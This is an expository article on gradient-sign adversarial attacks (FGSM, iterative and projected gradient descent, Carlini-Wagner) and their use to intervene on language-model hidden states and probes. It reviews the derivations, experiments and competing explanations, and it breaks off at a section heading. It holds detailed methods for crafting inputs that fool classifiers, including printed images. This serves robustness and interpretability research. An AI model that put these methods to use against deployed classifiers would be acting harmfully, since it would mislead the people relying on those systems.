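# Gradient-sign adversarial attacks (FGSM and PGD): their origins and their use to test what a model's internal representations do

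## Loss gradients, perturbation limits and probes

Gradient-sign adversarial attacks are algorithms that compute a small change to a neural network's input so that the network misclassifies it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which makes the change in a single step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, popularised projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many smaller steps. Both groups wanted to train image classifiers that were harder to fool. To find out what language models do with their internal vectors, Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, used the same two algorithms to change what a vector encoded about a sentence, then checked whether the model's word predictions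 changed too.

### The gradient with respect to the input

A classifier takes a list of numbers x, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. A neural network does this with a chain of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. The last layer produces one raw score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. C(x) denotes the label with the highest probability, as in Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016).

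The loss L(θ, x, y) is a single number that measures how badly a model with weights θ does on an input x whose correct label is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that can be changed. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, adjusting them to lower the loss while the examples stay fixed. An attack keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input to change the input so that the loss rises. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the gradient for training, can compute the one for an attack with no more computation.

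A very small model makes the difference plain. Suppose the model has three inputs and three weights and gives the correct class the probability p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The loss is −log p, and the two gradients are:

- with respect to the weights: −(1 − p)x
- with respect to the input: −(1 − p)w

The training gradient is therefore a multiple of the data, and the input gradient is a multiple of the weights. With w = (2, −1, 0.5) and p = 0.8, the input gradient is (−0.4, 0.2, −0.1). Lowering the first coordinate, raising the second or lowering the third increases the loss, and changes to the first have the largest effect. In a deep network, the input gradient has no such simple formula and varies from point to point, so it reliably predicts changes in the loss only close to x.

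Mądry and colleagues put training and attack into one expression:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack. With the weights fixed, it finds the change δ, within an allowed set S, that makes the loss as large as possible. The outer minimisation trains the model to withstand this attack. The work on hidden states uses only the inner maximisation, and the result there also depends on which changes S allows.

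### Norms and the ball of allowed changes

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Without a limit on the size of the change, the attack would be trivial, since one could swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog. The size is usually measured with a norm, which reduces a list of changes to one number. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the size of the largest change to any single coordinate.

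If x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.9) is changed by (0.1, −0.1, 0.05), the L2 norm of the change is √(0.01 + 0.01 + 0.0025) = 0.15, and the L∞ norm is 0.1.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm the perturbation may have, and the points within that budget form the ε-ball around x. Under L2 the ε-ball is an ordinary ball, and under L∞ it is a cube. With ε = 0.1, the cube spans 0.4 to 0.6 in the first coordinate, 0.1 to 0.3 in the second and 0.8 to 1.0 in the third. The changed point above, (0.6, 0.1, 0.95), is in this cube but outside the L2 ball of the same radius.

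The difference between the two shapes grows with the number of coordinates. An L∞ limit lets all n coordinates move by the full ε at once, so a corner of the cube lies ε√n from the centre. That distance is about 1.7ε for n = 3 and almost 28ε for the 768 coordinates of a typical language-model vector.

There is a decent argument for using L∞ with images. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that digital images often store 8 bits per pixel, which discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react to changes that small. But Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, an image classifier with a thousand classes, misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. They also concede that no norm perfectly measures what people perceive as similar.

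None of this reasoning applies to a vector inside a language model, because nobody looks at such a vector and it has no natural smallest unit like 1/255. Here ε limits how far an edited vector can be from the one the model computed, and the researcher has to find a sensible value by experiment.

### Targeted and untargeted attacks

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, so that C(x′) ≠ y, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label t, so that C(x′) = t. For example, an untargeted attack on a digit classifier tries to make it read a 3 as any other digit, while a targeted attack might try to make it read the 3 as an 8. Untargeted attacks use the gradient to increase the loss for the correct label, and targeted attacks use it to decrease the loss for t. Carlini and Wagner regard an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate alternative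 to running a targeted attack for every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original input. With only two classes, the distinction disappears because moving away from one label means moving towards the other.

Both versions need access to the model's weights, known as white-box access. With it, one backward pass gives the slope of the loss in every coordinate. Someone who could see only the model's outputs would have to estimate the same gradient by nudging one coordinate at a time, with an extra run for each. Alternatively, they could train a substitute model on the original's answers, attack the substitute, and hope that the adversarial examples also work on the original. Researchers who study hidden states don't need this workaround, because their work already requires access to the model's internals.

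### Hidden states and the [MASK] token

Much of the work on hidden states uses BERT, a language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues built at Google and described in *BERT* (2018). BERT splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. Each token enters as a vector of numbers, and each layer computes a new vector for every token, using the vectors of the tokens around it. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state, also called an embedding or a representation. The base version of BERT has 12 layers and 768 numbers per hidden state, and the large version has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers.

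To train BERT, Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens at random and replaced most of them with a placeholder, [MASK]. The model had to predict the original tokens from the words on both sides. It does this by feeding the last hidden state at each of these positions into a softmax over the whole vocabulary, so at a [MASK] position BERT is a classifier with 30,000 classes.

A researcher can split the model at any layer l. The layers up to l turn the sentence into hidden states, and the layers after l turn those states into a prediction. The researcher can alter a hidden state at layer l and then run the remaining layers on the altered version.

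### Probes

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) uses the sentence "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door". The missing verb must be "locks", not "lock", because its subject, "boy", is singular. The nearest noun, "keys", is plural and could mislead a model. A model that gets such sentences right must keep track of the subject's grammatical number, which raises the question of whether the hidden state at [MASK] contains it.

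A probe is a small classifier that tests whether a property, such as the subject's number, can be decoded from a model's hidden state. Belinkov (2021) sets out the method formally in *Probing Classifiers*. The researcher runs a trained language model, without altering its weights, on sentences labelled by subject number, saves the hidden state h at [MASK] in layer l, and trains the probe to predict singular or plural from h. If the probe does much better than guessing on new sentences, the property is decodable from that layer. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in h and compares it with a threshold. A nonlinear probe first passes the numbers through a small neural network.

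High accuracy can be misleading even at this stage. A flexible probe may memorise its training words. Belinkov describes John Hewitt and Percy Liang's check for this, which is to give the words random labels, retrain the probe and see whether it does nearly as well. A probe may also pick up the wrong property. If most subjects in the data agree in number with the nearest noun, a probe can score well by reading the number of that noun, such as "keys", instead of the subject's. Canby and colleagues therefore trained their probes for evaluation on a subset of sentences where the two numbers varied independently.

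A probe is a classifier whose input is a hidden state h, so adversarial attacks apply to it as they do to any other classifier. Its loss has a gradient with respect to h, and one can search an ε-ball around h for a vector that the probe classifies as plural.

### Decodable and used

Probing doesn't answer Belinkov's question, "Does model f use the information discovered by probe g?" The probe is trained separately from the language model, so its accuracy doesn't show what the model's later layers do with h. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, lists three ways an accurate probe can mislead. The probe may detect something that only correlates with the property, or something the later layers ignore. A sufficiently expressive probe can also score well by exploiting noise.

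Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether probes can detect a property that was no help in training. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, using only sentence pairs in which every subject was singular, about 102,000 in all. Because number never varied, tracking it could not help a network do the task. They then probed the networks' sentence vectors for subject number, using other sentences that included plurals. For one network type, the probe reached 78.8% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. It reached 79.5% when the same type of network was trained on an equal amount of ordinary data.

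Much of that information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues trained networks of this type on the ordinary data but started from random word vectors, the probe's accuracy fell from 76.5% to 67.7%, still well above chance. The result is strong evidence that a representation can contain a property the task did not require. It is weaker evidence about whether the networks use the property, because nobody altered the representations to see how the networks would behave.

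In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted information from BERT's hidden states. A probe of those states was 85% accurate at identifying where phrases begin, but deleting that information did not hurt word prediction.

More recently, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) found the same gap between what a probe can decode and what a network uses, in a task where the right answer is fully known. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, they trained two-layer networks to close nested brackets in the right order. In the string ([{}]), the nesting depth after each symbol is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. On the harder versions of the task, a probe's estimates of depth correlated with the true values at 0.67, but deleting the directions the probe relied on did not reduce accuracy. The networks did need one link in the attention mechanism, which passes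 information between positions. Blocking the link from a closing bracket to the opener it had to match lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by about one.

The model may still use depth, though. When Sharma and colleagues intervened inside the attention mechanism instead, they found that the depth and distance directions helped to compute where attention went. Barez and colleagues point out that unchanged performance after a deletion does not prove that the deleted information was unused. The model may hold a second copy of it or have another route to the same answer, so a lack of change in behaviour is harder to interpret than a change.

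Larger models also show a gap between what probes can read and what controls the output, though its size varies. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear methods could recover hierarchical relations between concepts from all four models tested. The directions found this way also had a fair amount of control over the predicted words in two Llama models, but often had little in Qwen3 14B. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports a starker gap in OLMo-2-1B. The task was to predict the output of a random process whose underlying condition shows only through noisy signals. A probe could read the ideal estimate of that condition from the model with high accuracy, but replacing the model's entire internal vector with one from another run failed to steer its output.

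Closing the gap requires setting the property and observing the effect. In causal inference, this is written do(Z = z′), which means that someone has set the variable Z to the value z′ from outside rather than observed it there. In the example of the boy and his keys, comparing sentences with singular and plural subjects would not isolate number. BERT does give plural subjects plural verbs, but the sentences also contain different words. Under do(Z = plural), the sentence stays the same and only the encoding of the subject's number in the hidden state changes. If the model now gives "lock" a higher probability than "locks", it was using that encoding. Canby and colleagues write do(Z = 0) for deleting the property without replacing it with another value.

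How a model should respond to an intervention depends on the task. Davies and colleagues give the example of completing "orangutans are ...", where "primates" is a good answer whether the sentence is about one orangutan or many. A competent model should therefore name the same category after do(Z = singular), but if the task is to choose between "is" and "are", it should switch to "is".

However, researchers can set grammatical number in BERT only indirectly, by changing a vector's 768 values until a probe classifies it as plural. The same change may also alter what the vector encodes about "keys" or the door. An edit counts as do(Z = plural) only to the extent that it changed the number of "boy" without changing anything else the vector encodes.

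## 2013 to 2015: the fast gradient sign method

### Searching for the smallest change

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example" and found such examples for every image network they studied. They looked for the smallest change r, in L2 norm, that would make a network give the image x a chosen wrong label t, with every pixel staying between 0 and 1. Since nobody can solve this problem exactly for a deep network, they minimised a combined cost instead:

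c‖r‖ + L(θ, x + r, t)

The first term grows with the size of the change, the second falls as the network becomes more confident in t, and the constant c sets the balance between them. For a given c they ran L-BFGS, an optimiser that takes many steps and uses the gradients from recent ones to estimate the objective's curvature. They then repeated the run with other values of c to look for the smallest change that still produced the label t. Finding a single adversarial example could therefore take several complete optimisations.

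AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs, labelled every picture in a set of altered photographs "ostrich", although they looked almost identical to the originals. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits measuring 28 × 28 pixels, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits almost unreadable, yet accuracy was still 51%, suggesting that the direction of a change mattered far more than its size.

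The altered images also fooled networks they were not designed to fool, a property now known as transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves. They trained two networks of different shapes on one half and a third network on the other half, then altered test digits to fool one of the first two. The other network trained on the same half got 26.2% of these digits wrong, and the network trained on the other half got 5.9% wrong. Random noise of the same size gave error rates of about 2.5%. When they enlarged the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1, the two networks' error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise still gave error rates below 3%.

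Szegedy and colleagues stressed that a deep network's output is a highly nonlinear function of its input. They suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" and are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, but so densely scattered that there is one near every image, much as there is a rational number near every real number. Many readers concluded that extreme nonlinearity caused adversarial examples. This explanation fitted badly with the paper's own finding that a linear classifier with a softmax output needed an average change of 0.062 before it got every digit wrong, hardly more than the 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers.

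Meanwhile, computer security researchers had developed a similar attack. Biggio, Corona and colleagues presented *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* at a conference in 2013 and posted it online in 2017. They changed an input by gradient descent on the classifier's score, and whenever a step went beyond a set distance from the original, they moved the point back to the edge of the allowed region. Projected gradient descent combines the same two steps. Their attack made a linear classifier mistake a 3 for a 7. In tests on PDF files, it often stalled against small neural networks because the score was almost flat far from the boundary between classes, so the gradient was close to zero. Adding a term that pulled the input towards real examples of the other class let the attack make progress again.

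### Deriving the one-step attack

Goodfellow and Szegedy had both worked on the 2013 paper. A year later, with Shlens, they replaced the whole search with one gradient computation. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For a small change η, the loss is approximately

L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + η₁g₁ + η₂g₂ + … + ηₙgₙ

L(x) is fixed, so the attack has to make the rest of the sum as large as possible while keeping every ηᵢ between −ε and ε. Each ηᵢ appears in only one term and has its own limit, so one can choose them separately. The best choice is +ε where the slope gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative, and in both cases the term contributes ε|gᵢ|. For all coordinates at once, this gives the fast gradient sign method:

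η = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. Coordinates with steep and shallow slopes move by the same amount, because an L∞ limit applies to each coordinate separately. An L2 limit applies to the combined size of the changes, so the largest predicted rise comes from a step in the direction of g.

The three-input model from the previous section had weights (2, −1, 0.5), gave the correct class a probability of 0.8 and had the input gradient (−0.4, 0.2, −0.1). With ε = 0.1, the attack adds (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1) to the input. The approximation gives a rise in loss of 0.1 × (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.07. The true rise is 0.081, and the probability falls to 0.74. No other change within the limit raises the loss more, because the loss depends only on the score w·x + b, which is exactly linear. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the method is exact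 for logistic regression in general, and a linear probe with two classes usually has the same form. In a deep network, the step is only a good guess at the change that raises the loss most.

Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues note in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) that the attacker clips the perturbed image to the valid range of pixel values, and that raising the loss does not guarantee a wrong label. For a targeted attack toward a label t, the attacker instead subtracts ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t)).

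Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, timed the fast gradient sign method and the L-BFGS search on a laptop. For a small MNIST network, the fast gradient sign method took 20 milliseconds per image and the L-BFGS search took over 4 seconds. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the times were 180 milliseconds and over 50 seconds. But the one-step method's changes to the images were four to five times as large in L2 norm.

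That comparison is somewhat unfair to the faster method. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used one ε for a whole dataset, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of the images, so many images got a bigger change than they needed, whereas the L-BFGS search fitted the change to each image. A sign step also moves every pixel by the full ε, which makes the total change large when measured by L2 even if it is small when measured by L∞. Their other finding, that on some datasets no ε, however large, made the network misclassify every image, is harder to attribute to an unfair comparison. A single step follows a direction computed at the starting point, and going further in that direction doesn't always help.

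### How small changes add up

The method came out of Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Consider a linear model with the score w·x, where an L∞ limit allows each input to change by at most ε. The change that lowers the score the most moves every input by ε against the sign of its weight. If there are n inputs and the weights have average magnitude m, the score falls by εmn. This drop grows with n even though the limit on each input stays the same.

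Suppose a linear classifier has 784 inputs, one for each pixel of an MNIST digit, and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. If the attack moves each pixel by ε = 0.25 in the direction that lowers the score, each pixel contributes 0.025 and the score falls by 0.025 × 784 = 19.6. If each pixel instead moves up or down by 0.25 at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the shift in score has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.025 × √784 = 0.7. If the score started at 9.2, which means a probability of 0.9999 for the correct class, the random noise would almost never change the classifier's answer. The attack would lower the score to −10.4, a probability of about 0.00003.

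Deep networks are not linear, but people build them from parts that nearly are, because such networks are easier to train. A rectified linear unit passes positive values through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A maxout unit computes several weighted sums and outputs the largest. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a step designed for a linear model should therefore work on these networks as well, and it did:

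| Model | Data | ε | Error rate | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier with softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Radial basis function (RBF) network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The last row shows an RBF network for contrast. It responds strongly only to inputs close to a stored point, so it is far from linear. It still made many mistakes, but with almost no confidence.

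An ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the full brightness range, so the change is visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defended this choice by arguing that an MNIST pixel is in effect either ink or no ink, and that people can easily read the altered digits. In their best-known example, a much smaller ε of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, changed GoogLeNet's label for a photograph from "panda" to "gibbon". That example is a single image, and the error rates in the table come from much larger changes.

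Increasing ε for a single digit gave more direct evidence of linearity. The maxout network's ten class scores changed in nearly straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. If adversarial examples occupied tiny, isolated regions, the correct label should have returned repeatedly as ε increased.

### Training on adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues had already tried mixing adversarial examples into the training data. A small MNIST network trained this way had a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for ordinary training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. L-BFGS was too slow for them to take the idea much further. With a one-step attack, Goodfellow and colleagues could afford to make new adversarial examples at every update, aimed at the network's current weights. They minimised the average of two losses:

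½ L(θ, x, y) + ½ L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y)

With adversarial training, the maxout network's error rate on fast-gradient-sign examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its error rate on ordinary digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network averaged 0.78% over five runs. When the trained network misclassified an adversarial example, its average confidence was still 81.4%. The 17.9% error rate applies only to a single-step attack, and later researchers found that some networks trained this way fail badly against attacks that take several smaller steps.

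Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether any disturbance during training would have worked as well by training two more networks with random noise. In one, every pixel moved up or down by exactly ε, and in the other, every pixel moved by a random amount of up to ε. These networks got 86.2% and 90.4% of the adversarial examples wrong, so the noise had given them practically no protection. The 784-pixel calculation explains why. Random noise produces shifts of around 0.7, so a network trained on it never encounters the shift of 19.6 that an adversarial example produces.

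For logistic regression, one can write down exactly what adversarial training does. Let s be the score in favour of the correct class, so that the ordinary loss is log(1 + e^(−s)). The worst allowed change lowers s by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, and the loss to minimise becomes

log(1 + e^(−(s − ε‖w‖₁)))

This resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss, but here the penalty is inside the exponential. Once s is much larger than ε‖w‖₁, the penalty fades, whereas weight decay keeps shrinking the weights. In practice, adversarial training of the maxout network worked well with ε = 0.25, but an L1 coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer left the network stuck with more than 5% error on its training data.

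### Early trials on hidden layers

Both groups also tried adversarial changes inside the network, years before anyone used them to study language models. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples for the outputs of each layer and trained the layers above on them. They saw an improvement only when they did this, and the examples for higher layers seemed to help most. Their network used sigmoid units, whose outputs cannot exceed 1.

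Goodfellow and colleagues got a different result with units that have no upper limit. Their networks learned to make the hidden activations very large, which weakened the attack without making the networks less sensitive to it in relative terms. An ε of 0.25 is large relative to a value of about 1 but negligible relative to a value of about 100. Perturbing the input usually worked better than perturbing the hidden layers, though with saturating units the two did about equally well. Rotating the hidden vector instead of adding to it removed the advantage of large activations, but it improved the network much less than perturbing the input did.

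Perturbing the last hidden layer during training caused a separate problem. Only one linear layer and a softmax follow it, and a linear layer cannot be flat around each training point while still giving different points different labels. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected the network to underfit, meaning that it would fail to fit even its training data, and they found that it did.

These experiments trained the network, so its weights could adapt, and they took the gradient from the network's own task. Later studies of hidden states freeze the weights, so training can't offset the perturbation by making the activations larger. Hidden states can still differ a lot in size between layers or models, so the same ε may change some much more drastically than others.

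### Why different models make the same mistakes

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simple explanation for transfer, where adversarial examples made for one model also fool another. Any change that points even partly along the gradient raises the loss, so the harmful directions fill a broad region. Models that learn the same task also tend to learn similar weights, so a step that harms one will often harm another. Transfer is harder to explain if adversarial examples come from nonlinearity and overfitting, because each network would then have its own quirks, and two networks trained on different images should not share their mistakes.

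Their experiment with an ensemble supports this. They trained twelve maxout networks from different random starting points and averaged the predictions. Adversarial examples designed against the whole ensemble gave a 91.1% error rate. Examples designed against just one of the twelve networks still gave 87.9%, so averaging removed very little of the attack's effect.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested whether different models give the same wrong answer. It took digits altered to fool a deep maxout network and showed them to a linear softmax classifier and an RBF network. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network both misclassified a digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and the maxout network, the figure was 54.3%. The linear classifier should agree more often if the deep network's errors come from its linear behaviour,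 so the result fits that explanation.

The 54.3% agreement weakens the case somewhat, because random choice among the nine wrong digits would give only about 11%. Even a very nonlinear model therefore shared many of the mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as a sign that the RBF network has a linear component. Another explanation is that some digits look alike, and any reasonable classifier will confuse the same pairs. The researchers claimed only that linear behaviour accounts for a significant proportion of transfer, which seems about right.

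Transfer may also depend on whether the attack changes the input or a hidden layer. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that attacks computed on image pixels transferred from one image classifier to another, while attacks computed on hidden layers showed little or no transfer. A likely reason is that all the classifiers receive the same pixels, but each develops its own coordinates for its hidden states, so a direction that matters in one model's hidden states may not matter in another's.

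### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, disputed the linear explanation of the method but not the method itself. The shift εmn grows with the number of inputs, but so does the score w·x that the attack has to overcome, provided the weights and pixels keep the same typical values. The ratio between the two therefore stays constant. In the 784-pixel example, the shift of 19.6 changes the classification only because the starting score was 9.2, and the linear argument doesn't determine how large that score should be.

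They tested this by enlarging MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and training linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s at each size. Fooling the classifier on 99% of the digits took a change with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread over the pixels, both come to about 0.16 per pixel, so the attack was no harder to see in the large images, even though they had more than fifty times as many pixels.

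Another of their test cases had no adversarial examples. They made 100 × 100 images with random noise in the left half and solid black or solid white in the right half. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To change its answer, one has to turn the right half grey and then the opposite colour, at which point a person would change their answer too. So a linear model with 10,000 inputs can be free of adversarial examples, and linearity in high dimensions is not sufficient to produce them, contrary to what Goodfellow and colleagues had said.

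Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that real images occupy only a thin part of the space of possible images. For example, two classes might lie in a plane, one near (1, 0) and the other near (−1, 0), with almost no variation in the second coordinate. The boundary x₁ = 0 separates them, and each class lies a distance of 1 from it. The boundary x₁ + 10x₂ = 0 separates them just as well, because x₂ is always close to zero in the data. But this boundary is tilted so that it passes within 0.1 of both classes, and a small move, mostly along x₂, crosses it.

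Such a tilt barely reduces a classifier's accuracy. In one of their calculations, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other. Tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the label of only 0.2% of the points. Ordinary test accuracy is therefore a poor way to detect that the boundary has moved close to the data.

Tanay and Griffin could control the tilt on the 3s and 7s through regularisation, which discourages a classifier from fitting its training data too closely. With strong regularisation, the weights pointed within about 4 degrees of the line joining the average 3 to the average 7, and the attack produced a visible blend of the two digits. With weak regularisation, the angle was about 83 degrees, and the classifier was fooled by much smaller, noise-like changes, which looked more like those that fool GoogLeNet. Tanay and Griffin inferred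 that deep networks have a nonlinear version of the same tilting, caused by overfitting.

For deep networks this was a hypothesis, and transfer counts against it. If a network's boundary tilts because the network has overfitted its training images, it is hard to see why the resulting examples would fool a network trained on other images. But both sets of images may have the same low-variance directions, which would make both networks tilt in similar ways. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) makes the related conjecture that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

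The linear account still explains why a model can withstand random noise but be fooled by a directed change of the same size, though it doesn't explain why the boundary is so close to the inputs. In a linear model with weights of equal size, the worst allowed change moves the score √n times as far as typical random-sign noise does. That factor is 28 for the small digits and 200 for the large ones, regardless of the original score.

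The claim that networks are locally linear is only approximately true. If the loss were exactly linear within the ε-cube, one sign step would reach the best corner and further steps would gain nothing. In practice, repeated steps work better, which Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) cite in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* as evidence that local nonlinearity matters. They found that the images a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to a class vary in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible dimensions, compared with roughly 20 for real photographs of that class, and they suggest that any image is therefore close to every class. There is still no consensus on what causes adversarial examples. Other researchers attribute them to patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people, or, like Gorton and Lewis (2025) in *Adversarial Examples Are Not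 Bugs, They Are Superposition*, to the way networks pack many features into fewer dimensions.

The fast gradient sign method works whichever explanation is right, as long as the gradient remains a fair guide over a distance of ε, which it always does for a linear probe. Tilting is the more worrying possibility for anyone who attacks a probe. Tanay and Griffin found that regularisation prevented tilting only when the classifier worked on raw pixels. When they first rescaled the data to have equal variance in every direction, the classifier's error rate was still only 1.5%, but changes of around 10⁻¹⁸ were enough to fool it. A probe works on hidden states, which aren't pixels either, so it could classify grammatical number accurately and still have a boundary tilted along directions in which hidden states barely vary. A step across that boundary might change the probe's output without changing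 anything the language model uses.

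## 2016 to 2018: repeated steps and projected gradient descent

### The basic iterative method

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, divided the single step of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) into many small ones and recomputed the gradient before each. Their basic iterative method starts at the original image, x₀ = x, and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

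where α is the size of each small step. The clipping rule treats every colour value of every pixel separately. If a value has moved more than ε from the original, the rule resets it to the limit, and it also keeps the value between 0 and 255, the range of an 8-bit image. With ε = 16, a value that began at 250 can end anywhere from 234 to 255.

Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 on this scale. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. A pixel value that moves in the same direction at every step therefore reaches its limit a few steps before the end.

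They also made a targeted version, which moves the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Their network, Inception v3, used classes from the ImageNet photograph collection. Many of these are nearly alike, so an untargeted attack may only make the network misclassify one breed of sled dog as another.

On all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, FGSM halved the network's accuracy at ε = 2, the smallest value tested. Raising ε to 32 hardly lowered it more. Accuracy approached zero only near ε = 128, where people could not recognise the pictures either. The basic iterative method fooled the network more often than FGSM when ε was below about 48, and the least-likely-class version made it misclassify most images even at fairly small ε. At ε = 16, the iterative methods needed 20 gradient computations per image, while FGSM needed one.

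### Photographs of adversarial images

Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adversarial images would still fool a network that received them through a camera. They printed altered and unaltered images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a hand-held phone in ordinary indoor light, cropped the photographs automatically and gave them to the same network. They did not adapt the attacks to the camera. Their main measure was the destruction rate. Among the images that an attack had caused the network to misclassify, this was the share that the network classified correctly again after printing and photography.

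The table gives the results for ε = 16. Each attack had its own random sample of 102 images, and the network classified between 71% and 80% of the unaltered photographs correctly.

| Attack | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photographs of them | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

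The attack that did best on the digital files did worst on paper, while the single-step attack lost little of its effect. Kurakin and colleagues then repeated the test using only images that the network had mislabeled with at least 80% confidence. FGSM's destruction rate fell to 5.1%, but the rate rose to 60.0% for the basic iterative method and 87.5% for the least-likely-class version. They suggest that the iterative methods reach high confidence through subtle adjustments to exact pixel values, which printing and photography destroy. Their tests with artificial distortions fit this explanation. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid as many as 80% to 90% of the iterative attacks, while changes in brightness and contrast undid under 5% of the FGSM and basic iterative ones.

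Wiyatno and colleagues note that the printed images seem to work only in limited conditions, with the page directly in front of the camera and little variation in distance, angle and light. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with a newer phone and computed the attack's loss from the network's predictions on the photographs. With that change, both FGSM and its multi-step successor reduced accuracy on photographs to zero in many cases, but the same images worked poorly as digital files.

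Repeated steps fit the change more closely to whatever supplies the gradient, but they do not by themselves make an attack fragile. In 2016, the gradient came from a network that took exact pixel values as input. When it comes from a probe, the closer fit adds to the risk that a tilted boundary already poses.

### Carlini and Wagner's search for the smallest change

Carlini and Wagner took the other route open in 2016 and improved the search that Szegedy and colleagues had begun. Their attack has no fixed ε. For a target label t, its L2 version minimises

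‖δ‖₂² + c · max( Z_other − Z_t, 0 )

where Z_t is the network's raw score for t and Z_other is the highest score among the remaining classes. The second term vanishes once t is in the lead, and from then on the attack only has to shrink the change. To find a good value for c, they ran up to 20 searches of 10,000 steps each. That can mean 200,000 gradient computations for one image, compared with Kurakin's 20, so the method suits someone who wants to know how small a successful change can be. The iterative method answers a cheaper question, whether it can find a successful change within a given budget.

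Carlini and Wagner also compared ways to keep pixels between 0 and 1. One was to take a gradient step and then clip the pixels to that range, which they already called projected gradient descent. They preferred to write each pixel as a function whose values always stay in the range, because clipping can disturb optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. To avoid getting stuck in a local minimum, they started the search from several random points near the image.

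### Projection and convergence

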